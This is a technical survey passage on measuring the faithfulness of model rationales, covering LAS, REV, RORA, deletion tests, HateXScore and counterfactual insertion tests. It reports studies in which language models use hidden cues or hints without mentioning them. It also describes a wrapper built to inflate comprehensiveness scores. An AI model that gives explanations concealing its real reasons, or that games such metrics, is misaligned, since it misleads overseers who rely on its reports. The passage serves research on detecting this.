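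A deeper difficulty is that the definition of leakage includes explanations that a verifier counts as successful. "The comment calls another user an idiot" doesn't restate the label, but it leaks because a simulator can infer "remove" from it. By this definition, human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI, and Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad.

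When 97% of rationales leak the label, the other 3% determine half the score, so each of them has about 32 times the weight of a leaking one. The classification of rationales as leaking or not leaking is also unreliable. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 cases, and they could infer the label from 87 of the 214 rationales that the model simulator had classed as not leaking. Of the 159 rationales that scored 1 with the model simulator, only 50 also scored 1 with a person. Another 104 scored 0 with a person, often because the person could predict the label without the rationale. The model simulator was T5-Base, so a stronger one might agree with people more closely.

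With this simulator, human explanations scored 14.7 points on the commonsense questions and 4.3 on natural language inference. The best of four methods scored 10.3 and 6.7. It generates an explanation for every possible answer, and a classifier then uses these explanations to pick an answer. The scores had no clear relation to crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could infer the label from the explanation alone.

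### REV

Wiegreffe and colleagues used a simpler version of the same test, which measures how much the rationale improves predictions of the correct label. Both versions count only whether predictions are right or wrong, so they can't show that a rationale made the simulator more confident. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead of accuracy and changes the baseline that the rationale has to improve on.

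One test starts with a vacuous rationale, a sentence that combines the input and the label without adding anything to either. If the question is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A real rationale should help a model predict the label better than this sentence does.

The theory behind the score is conditional V-information. Ordinary information theory counts everything that a text reveals in principle, even if it is in a code that nobody can read. V-information counts only what models in a chosen family V can use. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y, given the vacuous rationale B, is

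H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log f[b](y) that any model f in V can reach,

where f[b](y) is the probability that f gives to label y after reading b. The information that the rationale R adds is the fall in this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B).

In practice, Chen and colleagues fine-tune two T5 models to predict the label. One, g′, reads only the vacuous rationale b, and the other, g, reads the real rationale r as well. The score for one case is

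REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. The rationale that cold slows decay might raise this to 0.8, for a score of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 with natural logarithms. A rationale that only repeats b leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores 0. A rationale for choosing the cupboard might lower it to 0.2 and score −0.92.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with better human explanations than CoS-E, vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on both accuracy-based measures. Chen and colleagues also compared a model that writes the label first with one that writes the rationale first. The label-first model scored slightly higher on REV (0.584 against 0.560), and human raters also ranked it higher, but it scored lower on the other two measures.

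REV can be positive for a wrong label. When Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two early large language models, average scores were close for right and wrong predictions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but GPT-3's average REV was slightly lower (0.92 against 0.99). The reasoning supported the answers the models gave but was little help in telling which were right.

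### RORA

REV can undervalue good rationales, especially in classification, because the vacuous rationale contains the label and a model that reads it may already be almost certain of the answer. If that model, g′, gives the label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale can score no more than 0.01. This isn't a serious problem on ECQA, because a sentence about mushrooms and a refrigerator doesn't reveal which word was the answer. When the labels are a fixed pair such as "true" and "false", the sentence often does reveal the label. This may partly explain why REV scores on e-SNLI were tiny (0.075 for human explanations), although Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to explanations that follow a template.

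Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, drop the vacuous rationale. They treat a rationale R as a mixture of leaking words R_L and everything else, and try to measure only what the rest adds to the input X:

S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X).

Deleting the leaking words is harder than it sounds, because they are tangled up with the argument. Jiang and colleagues instead train a predictor that can't benefit from them:

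1. **Find the leaking words.** A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. An attribution method scores how much each word contributes to its predictions, and words above a threshold count as leaks. The model is deliberately weak, so that it relies on giveaway words because it can't follow the reasoning.
2. **Rewrite them for every label.** A language model fills in the marked words again, once for each possible label. Suppose a rationale for keeping the barbecue comment says that the swear word is slang and the comment should stay up. One version still says "stay up" and another says "come down", but both keep the correct label, "keep".
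3. **Train a predictor that works on every version.** A predictor that relied on "stay up" would do well on one version and badly on the other, so the training penalises it.

If L_e is the prediction loss on the version rewritten for label e, the predictor Φ minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w L_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The number w scales the predictor's outputs. If a different scale would lower the loss on any version, the gradient isn't zero and the second term adds a penalty. The penalty is zero only if the predictor's confidence suits every version, which isn't possible while it relies on words that change between versions. λ controls the size of the penalty.

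A separate model Θ predicts the label from the input alone. The final score is the average of

log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

over the original test rationales. If the input alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.50 and a rationale raises it to 0.56, the score is log(0.56/0.50) = 0.11.

Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. One asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written facts are that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. A good measure should give these facts about the same score with or without the sentence "The answer is True", and should score them well above the bare answer. In the table, the accuracy gain is the measure that Wiegreffe and colleagues used:

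| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA passes. LAS is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaked the label, which left the non-leaking group empty. REV is highest for the bare answer, "The answer is True", probably because the restated question had left a little doubt about the label, which the bare answer removed and the facts did not.

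The comparison on ECQA was less one-sided. REV scored the human explanations above the bare answer (0.284 against −0.010), as did RORA (1.30 against 0.025). LAS scored the bare answer higher (0.506 against 0.365). Much of REV's failure therefore depends on having a fixed set of labels, but classifiers usually have one.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their method without its protection against leaks. The protection hardly changed the score for the human-written facts (0.121 without it, 0.115 with it), but it lowered the score for GPT-4's rationales from 0.501 to 0.283, apparently because their wording gave away much of the label. With protection, GPT-4's rationales still scored more than twice as high as the human-written facts, perhaps because the facts are bare lists that leave the reader to work out the argument.

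The protection made no difference when ranking whole models. Human raters ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and both RORA and the plain accuracy gain gave the same order. On individual rationales, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still too weak to rely on for a single decision.

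RORA scores also depend heavily on the predictor. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5-Base with DeBERTa, a stronger model for this kind of task, the score for the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. A very large λ pushed all the scores toward zero. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same setup.

RORA might also discard legitimate grounds, because its first step finds leaks by their association with a label and can't tell a word that gives the label away from a word that justifies it. In content moderation, for example, "insult" and "threat" are strongly associated with removal but may also be the reasons for it. Trivia questions don't test this problem well, since "true" and "false" are seldom part of the argument.

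### What researchers use now

Instead of training a simulator, the three studies from 2026 all use a general-purpose language model as the judge, which is much easier. RORA needs one model to find leaks, another to rewrite them and two more to compute the score, all trained for the dataset. An inconsistency rate needs one prompt, and the result is easy to understand.

A verifier that hasn't trained on the model's outputs also can't learn patterns specific to them. Suppose a model writes long rationales when it removes a comment and short ones when it keeps one. A simulator trained on these outputs could predict the label from the rationale's length. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they added noise to a model's input until its labels and rationales deteriorated. The LAS score barely changed, which they attribute to the simulator having trained on the same deteriorated outputs.

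Unlike the older tests, the newer ones don't try to measure whether a rationale adds new information. A verifier therefore gives "This comment should be removed" a perfect score. Deleting the conclusion, as Liang and colleagues did, is a rough substitute for RORA's leak detection. It works when the rationale has a fixed layout but is harder to apply to ordinary prose. LAS, REV and RORA are now mostly useful for understanding what a consistency rate leaves out. Researchers have also tested measures of this kind against each other, as in the FRAME framework.

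### Rationales invented afterwards

Every score in this section depends only on the input, the rationale and a label. Two systems that produce the same rationales and labels for the same inputs get the same scores, even if they reach their labels in different ways.

A model that removes comments because they mention a new restaurant, but cites a swear word as the reason, would therefore pass a verifier's test. Its REV and RORA scores could also be high if its rationales contained real arguments, because neither measure tests for causes that the rationales leave out.

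Hase and colleagues introduced their measure because similarity to human explanations couldn't show faithfulness, and Liang and colleagues describe simulatability as a test oriented toward faithfulness. The 2020 results give a reason to doubt that it tests this. Two of the models in that study differed mainly in whether they had their label before generating the explanation. On natural language inference, the model that had its label first scored 4.3, while the other scored −15.8. Having the label makes it easier to generate an explanation that points to it, whether or not the explanation describes how the model reached the label.

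The loan rationales show that a claim can be accurate even when it describes a comparison the model did not make. The larger model that wrote the training examples had access to similar past applications and to statistics for the whole dataset. The smaller models learned to write in the same way, but in use they receive only the new application. One of them still wrote that several of the applicant's details were identical across similar records of default. Liang and colleagues checked such claims against the past applications and found support for them in 98–99% of cases, so the models had evidently learned real patterns. The verifier received only the text, so it could not detect that the model had no past records to compare when it labelled the application.

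## Removing the cited evidence to see whether the label changes

Deleting the passages that a rationale quotes and running the classifier again tests whether those passages affected the label, which a verifier can't do. If a model removed the barbecue comment because of the swear word, it should be less likely to remove the same comment without that word. The test needs text to delete, so it applies to extractive rationales and to any quotations inside free-text ones.

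### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, gave the test its usual form. If x is the input, r the quoted words and y the label the model gave to the full input, then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r).

Suppose a model gives "remove" a probability of 0.90 on the full barbecue comment, 0.35 without the words it quoted and 0.80 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better, so the model seems to have relied mostly on the quoted words.

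Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model gave its label a higher probability after the quotation was removed, which is odd if the quotation was the reason for the label. The scores use probabilities because comparing labels alone would miss some large effects. With two labels, for example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 leaves the decision unchanged.

A rationale that quotes the whole comment gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so scores are comparable only between rationales of similar length. Many explanation methods score every word, which avoids having to choose a length. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by removing the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results. They also repeat the test with random scores to show how much the model's confidence falls when arbitrary words are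 removed.

They compared attention, which uses weights inside the model, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output on many partly deleted copies of the input:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Attention | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.212 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
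| e-SNLI | 0.437 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, the attention scores were no better than random ones, which is hard to tell from 0.037 and 0.122 alone. LIME did best, but it has an advantage because it finds important words by deleting words, which is also how the test checks them.

The scores can also differ sharply from human annotation. On Evidence Inference, attention matched the human-marked evidence far better than the other methods did (0.506 against 0.014–0.016 on a measure of ranking quality), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, meaning that removing the words it highlighted made almost no difference to the classifier's output. The classifier was poor, though, with an F1 score of 0.429, and removing the top-ranked words had little effect on its predictions under any method.

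### When the evidence is redundant

Suppose a comment calls another user an idiot in one sentence and a moron in the next, and either insult would be enough for removal. The model quotes "idiot". Deleting that word lowers the probability of "remove" only from 0.90 to 0.89, because "moron" is still there. Comprehensiveness is 0.01, although the model did use the word it quoted.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe a WikiAttack comment that contained two attacks. The annotators marked only one, and deleting it changed the model's probability by 0.001. Such redundancy seems common in longer texts. When Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deleted the highlighted 10% of words from film reviews, their classifier still gave its original label a probability of 77.7% on average.

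Redundancy also limits how high a score can go. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with a toy model that has four inputs and outputs

0.7 × (A or B) + 0.3 × (C or D).

With all four present, the output is 1. Removing A changes nothing, then removing B lowers the output by 0.7, removing C changes nothing further, and removing D brings it to 0. The average drop from the original output over the four steps is (0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1)/4 = 0.6, and no other order gives a higher average. If the model instead requires "A and B" and "C and D", the best order averages 0.925. A perfect explanation of the first model therefore scores far below a perfect explanation of the second.

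Real classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly as good as possible for the first and mediocre for the second. They rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

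Finding the exact limits requires checking every order in which the words could be removed, which is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps a few promising orders at each step. Rescaling the scores changed which models ranked as most faithfully explained. They list eleven earlier studies that had compared raw scores across models.

This makes complete rankings of words comparable, but it doesn't help with the model that quoted only "idiot". Deleting that word still doesn't change the label, so the score can't distinguish a word the model used alongside another from a word it ignored.

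A sufficiency test gives the model only the cited words and checks whether it still produces the label. The result can mislead when a model leans heavily towards one label, because the model will give that label whatever it reads and any quotation will appear sufficient. If "idiot" alone gives "remove" a probability of 0.88, that could reflect the model's general lean towards "remove" rather than the effect of the word.

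### The empty-input baseline and human rationales

Carton and colleagues correct for this leaning by running the model on an empty input. In ERASER's terms (they turn sufficiency the other way up, so that higher is better), their normalisation is

D = p(y | x) − p(y | empty input)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / D

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / D.

Both results are limited to between 0 and 1, and 1 is best. If the model in the barbecue example gives "remove" a probability of 0.10 on an empty comment, D is 0.80 and the rationale still scores well, with normalised comprehensiveness of 0.55/0.80 = 0.69 and normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875.

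A different model might keep the comment with probability 0.95, and give "keep" 0.94 when it reads only "great barbecue". Sufficiency is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. But if the model gives "keep" 0.93 on an empty comment, D is only 0.02 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The quotation accounts for half of a very small difference. (When D is this small, tiny changes in probability also make the normalised scores jump about.)

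Carton and colleagues built this to examine human rationales, which researchers had been treating as the gold standard. They tested four types of classifier on six datasets, and the human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, the rationales' comprehensiveness was only 0.3–0.5 before normalisation. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest.

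Normalisation explained some of the odd results. In WikiAttack, the rationale for a harmless comment is usually empty. Before normalisation, these rationales seemed more sufficient than the ones for attacks, because RoBERTa labelled a comment harmless unless something in it suggested otherwise. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than an empty input. In FEVER, normalisation largely removed a gap in comprehensiveness between "supports" and "refutes", which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one of the two labels.

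A human rationale may score low because the model relied on a shortcut, so a low score isn't evidence that the annotator was wrong. A fall in the model's predicted probability may not reduce accuracy, either. On MultiRC, RoBERTa became less confident when it read only the human-marked sentences, but more of its labels were right.

One of their examples is harder to classify. The first sentence says that a man sits on a couch, the second says that he is "laying down" on it, and the annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction. The probability of "contradiction" fell by 0.999 when those words were removed and by 0.998 when only those words were kept. Carton and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't learned that sitting excludes lying down. But the model had never had to label a pair of bare verbs, and it may have failed to interpret them.

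### When the text is broken

Deleting the cited evidence usually leaves text unlike anything in the training data. A classifier's confidence may then fall because the evidence is gone or because the remaining text is ungrammatical and strange, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe an extreme case in which a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol during sentiment training, so its answer depends largely on how its weights happened to be initialized, and so does every score calculated from that answer.

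One experiment removed the same random words in five different ways. Accuracy varied with the method, so the missing words weren't the only thing that mattered. On short film reviews, replacing words with blank vectors lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask symbol. Cutting words out altogether, the most natural meaning of "deletion", lowered another model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from its attention mechanism.

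There are several remedies, and none is complete:

- **Compare with random removal.** If deleting one random word lowers the probability of "remove" by 0.05 on average, then 0.50 of the 0.55 fall in the barbecue example is specific to the quoted word. This allows for the general damage of losing a word, but some words do more damage to a sentence than others.
- **Fill the gap with plausible words.** Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the model's predictions over likely replacements, so that it reads something closer to normal text. When Hase, Xie and Bansal tried this with many words missing at once, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.
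- **Train the model on masked text.** Hase, Xie and Bansal add a second copy of every training example with 50–95% of its words hidden and the same label. The model then meets such text before the test does.

Training on masked text had the largest effect. It improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points, nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. Explanation scores mostly got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase, Xie and Bansal take such falls as a sign that broken text had inflated the original scores. That probably explains part of the fall, but a model trained on incomplete text may also learn to use redundant evidence, which would lower comprehensiveness by making the model depend less on the words removed.

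Another objection to retraining, raised by Hsia and colleagues, is that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. This is decisive against training a separate model just for the test, but less so if an organisation trains on masked text from the start and deploys that model. Carton and colleagues, who used retraining for a different purpose, trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone, and on three of six datasets it beat a model trained and tested on the full text. This is good evidence that the rationales contain the information the task needs, but it is no evidence that the original model used them.

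Hsia and colleagues also showed that the scores can fail badly if someone optimises for them. They wrapped a film review classifier in a program that detects whether an input is an ordinary review, a set of highlighted words, or a review with the highlighted words removed. The program returns the classifier's own answer for ordinary reviews, complete confidence in the label for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in it for reviews without them.

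The wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 and its explanations of ordinary reviews were essentially unchanged. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. Nobody is likely to deploy such a wrapper, but a model trained to maximise comprehensiveness could learn to inflate its score in the same way.

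### HateXScore

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, combine a deletion test with three other checks to score models' explanations of hate speech decisions. The total is the plain average of four components, each between 0 and 1:

1. **Conclusion.** The explanation states whether the text is hateful.
2. **Quotation faithfulness.** Masking the quoted words has the expected effect on the model.
3. **Target group.** The explanation names a protected group from a list, by default the United Nations' list.
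4. **Consistency.** The verdict fits the second and third components. A "hateful" verdict passes if the quotation scores at least 0.3 and the explanation identifies a group.

If p is the probability that the text is hateful, the quotation score is

|p(original) − p(masked)| for a "hateful" verdict

1 − |p(original) − p(masked)| for a "non-hateful" verdict,

and 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or quotes the entire text.

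Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets, including one in Chinese (ToxiCN) and one in Korean (KOLD). GPT-4o had the highest total on all six. Mistral-7B, an early small model, shows how far the total can diverge from accuracy:

| Dataset | GPT-4o: total | Quotation | Accuracy | Mistral-7B: total | Quotation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.881 | 0.677 | 76.6% | 0.583 | 0.195 | 67.0% |
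| Latent Hatred | 0.829 | 0.677 | 72.3% | 0.565 | 0.216 | 40.3% |
| HASOC | 0.832 | 0.850 | 56.2% | 0.530 | 0.385 | 57.2% |
| HateCheck | 0.901 | 0.813 | 92.2% | 0.551 | 0.156 | 85.3% |
| ToxiCN | 0.906 | 0.774 | 68.6% | 0.548 | 0.298 | 65.3% |
| KOLD | 0.942 | 0.792 | 74.1% | 0.411 | 0.217 | 55.2% |

On HateCheck, Mistral got 85.3% of labels right while quoting words that had little effect on its labels. Larger models didn't reliably quote better. Across Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, accuracy on HateXplain rose from 31.0% to 55.5% and then 57.1%, while the quotation score rose from 0.294 to 0.447, then fell to 0.365.

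The total summarizes these differences only coarsely. Every model almost always stated a conclusion on the four English datasets, which gave it a quarter of the marks. An explanation of a "hateful" verdict that names a group and has a quotation score of 0.30 gets (1 + 0.30 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.825. With a quotation score of 0.29, it fails the consistency check and the total drops to 0.57.

### Absolute changes and "non-hateful" verdicts

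HateXScore's quotation score uses the absolute change in probability when the quoted words are masked, so it doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall. Suppose a model labels a post hateful with probability 0.60 and quotes "only joking", and masking those words raises the probability to 0.95. The quotation was evidence against the label, so its comprehensiveness is −0.35, but its quotation score is 0.35, which counts as meaningful support. Dropping the absolute value and setting negative results to zero would fix this.

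The rule for "non-hateful" verdicts is harder to judge. A quotation gets the full score of 1 if masking it changes nothing, so a model that keeps the barbecue comment could get that score by quoting "from a new". The rule still has a reasonable basis, because "non-hateful" usually means that something is absent, and the verdict on a harmless comment doesn't have to depend on any one passage. If masking a supposedly innocent passage changes the probability a lot, the passage is worth re-examining.

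But the rule penalises the most informative rationales. For example, a post might repeat a slur in order to condemn it. The model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.10 and quotes the condemnation, which is what makes the post acceptable. Masking the condemnation leaves only the slur, so the probability rises to 0.90 and the quotation scores 0.20. A random fragment of the same post might score 1. The rule is defensible as a check for hidden triggers, but it doesn't measure whether a quotation explains the verdict, and its scores shouldn't be averaged with those for "hateful" verdicts.

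GPT-4o's results on HASOC suggest that this matters in practice. About half of the posts there are hateful, but the published accuracy and F1 score imply that GPT-4o called only about 14% of them hateful. It had the lowest accuracy of the seven models and the highest total. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt, it called only about 2% of the posts hateful, and its total rose from 0.832 to 0.933. (These estimates treat the F1 score as the score for the hateful class. The paper calls it a macro-average, but some of the published values are impossible for one.)

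The published consistency rule for "non-hateful" verdicts also can't have produced these results. It requires a quotation score below 0.3 and no mention of a protected group, so a quotation that changes nothing would receive the maximum faithfulness score but fail the consistency check. On KOLD, GPT-4o named a group in 99.7% of explanations but passed the consistency check in 98.0%. Under the published rule, this would be possible only if GPT-4o labeled nearly every post hateful. Its accuracy would then have been close to 50%, because half of the posts are not hateful, but it was 74.1%.

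Hu and Lee checked HateXScore against three annotators, who judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. For quotations, Fleiss' kappa was 0.758 among the annotators and 0.783 with HateXScore as a fourth rater. However, the annotators had to say whether the quoted text influenced the prediction, which they couldn't tell by reading. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a user study on hate speech, found that participants couldn't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The agreement therefore mainly supports HateXScore as a measure of plausibility.

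When a model's label differed from the dataset's, annotators sided with the model in 74.8% of cases if its explanation scored above 0.5, and in 22.7% otherwise. A high score on a disputed label could therefore help find mistakes in a dataset, whatever it reveals about the model.

### Quotations that a model gives for its own label

A language model can quote the words behind its label on request, which takes much less computation than running LIME. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with human annotations and with attribution scores calculated from the model's internals. They used three classification tasks, including sentiment classification (in English, Danish and Italian) and forced labour detection. In the first version of the study, which covered only those two tasks, self-explanations matched the human annotations more closely than the attribution scores did and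 were about as faithful as those scores.

The later version ran its masking test on two of the three tasks. The test masks words in order of importance, but the words in a quotation are not ranked by importance, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them greedily by how much each one affected the prediction. This favours the self-explanations, because their ranking is based on the effect that the test measures, whereas attribution methods have to identify the influential words in advance. A good result shows that the quotation contains some influential words, but not that the model could identify which ones they were.

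Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Mind the Gap*. On three other classification tasks, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they found that the models' quotations largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully reflect how the models reached their decisions. They describe such a quotation as the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One of their concerns is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. A deletion test should therefore use the same prompt, including the request for a rationale, on the original and the edited input, so that a different prompt can't be what changes the label.

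### When the model gives no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities needed to calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for hate speech classifiers in Hindi, Telugu and English, but not for GPT-4o and two other prompted models, because their probabilities were unavailable. Hu and Lee did score GPT-4o, but did not explain how they obtained its probabilities.

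The simplest substitute is to run each prompt many times and count the labels. If the label is "remove" in 90 of 100 runs on the full comment and 35 of 100 runs on the edited one, comprehensiveness is about 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.06. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 0.13, so smaller effects are hard to distinguish from noise. The method needs a temperature at which the model's answers vary.

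For models that reason before answering, counting the labels over repeated runs is often better than using the final label's probability, even when that probability is available. The probability depends on the reasoning the model has just written, and it may be close to 1 whichever label that reasoning reached. Repeated runs also capture how removing the evidence changes the reasoning.

If repeated runs cost too much, a researcher can run each input once and report how often the label changes, but this misses effects too small to change the label. A researcher who has reference labels can also compare accuracy on full texts with accuracy on rationales alone, as Carton and colleagues did. This comparison needs only the labels, but it can't assess an individual rationale.

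*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) has the model do the deletion itself. The model labels a text and then redacts the words it considers necessary for the label. A fresh session, with no record of the first, then tries to label the redacted text. If it still reaches the same label, the model failed to redact some of the evidence for it. In the ordinary test, a label may survive because uncited passages also support it. That explanation is less plausible here, because the model has to remove every passage that would be enough for the label. A model could pass by redacting nearly everything, so the amount of redaction needs checking too. Faithfulness varied so much between models and datasets that the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general.

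## Changing the input to see whether the rationale reports what changed the label

When a free-text rationale doesn't quote the input, researchers can test it by adding text to the input instead of deleting a passage. If inserting one word changes the label, a faithful rationale for the new label should mention that word.

Suppose a model keeps the barbecue comment. A researcher inserts "downtown" before "restaurant" and runs the model again in a fresh session. The model now removes the comment and explains that the swear word is a personal attack. The swear word was there both times, so it can't account for the change. The rationale doesn't mention "downtown", the only difference between the two inputs.

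Each insertion tests whether the label changes (influence) and whether the new rationale cites the insertion (mention). An influential insertion that the rationale omits counts against the rationale, but a mention proves little because the model may mention most of what it reads.

### From hints to inserted words

Early tests used cues that the researchers expected to sway the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples with the multiple-choice options reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)". Cues like this could heavily influence the models' answers, but the models left the cue out of their step-by-step reasoning and gave other grounds for the answer. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a post about the work, Turpin adds that clear cases of this are very easy to find.

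Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to the prompt, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

A hint can only test a cue that somebody has thought of. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search for insertions that change the label. For each input, a T5 model trained to fill gaps in text proposed four insertions at each of four positions, and a simpler program tried random adjectives and adverbs in the same way.

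One e-SNLI item pairs a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". The model under test answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the sentence was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

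Atanasova and colleagues tested four ways of training a model to label items and explain the labels. They searched for text that changed the label when inserted into an item but that the explanation didn't mention. Depending on the training method, they found such an insertion for 31–37% of e-SNLI items, 49–59% of CoS-E items, and 43–52% of items in ComVE, where the model must say which of two sentences defies common sense. The search tried up to 32 insertions per item and needed only one to succeed, so a longer search would find more failures. The figures therefore don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful.

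### Phi-CCT

This test also lets a model pass by repeating its entire input as the explanation, because the test checks for a mention only when an insertion changed the label. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, argue that a useful explanation must also leave out what had no influence. Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) uses every insertion and measures the correlation between how far each one moved the label probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it.

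In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues simplified this into Phi-CCT, which needs no probabilities. It is the correlation between influence and mention when both are yes-or-no results. Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions:

| | Rationale mentions the insertion | Rationale omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Label stays the same | 15 | 65 | 80 |

If a and b are the counts in the first row, and c and d those in the second, then

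φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

= (15 × 65 − 5 × 15) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70) = 900 / 1,833 = 0.49.

A score of 1 means that the rationales mention exactly the insertions that changed the label, and 0 means that they are just as likely to mention insertions that didn't change it.

This model would score 75% on the older test, because it mentions 15 of the 20 influential insertions. A model that mentions all 100 insertions would score 100%. Its phi is undefined, because a correlation requires both quantities to vary, and researchers count it as zero. A model that mentions 90% of insertions at random has a defined phi. It mentions 18 of the 20 influential insertions and 72 of the other 80, so it scores 90% on the older test, but its phi is zero because the numerator is 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0.

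Another version of the older score is even easier to pass. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the share of all insertions that change the label without being mentioned in the rationale. If only 2 of 100 insertions change the label and the model mentions neither, it still scores 0.98. The paper therefore also reports the share of label-changing insertions that the model mentions, which would be zero in this example.

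Phi has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how often insertions change the label. Let h be the mention rate for influential insertions, f the rate for the others, q the share of insertions that are influential and m the share that the rationales mention. The formula can then take the form

φ = (h − f) × √[q(1 − q) / m(1 − m)].

In the example, h is 0.75, f is 0.19 and q is 0.20. If h and f stay the same but half the insertions are influential, phi rises to 0.56. If only 1.4% are, as Siegel and colleagues found for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on ComVE, it falls to 0.17. When influential insertions are this rare, unnecessary mentions far outnumber necessary ones, so models that write short explanations tend to get a higher phi.

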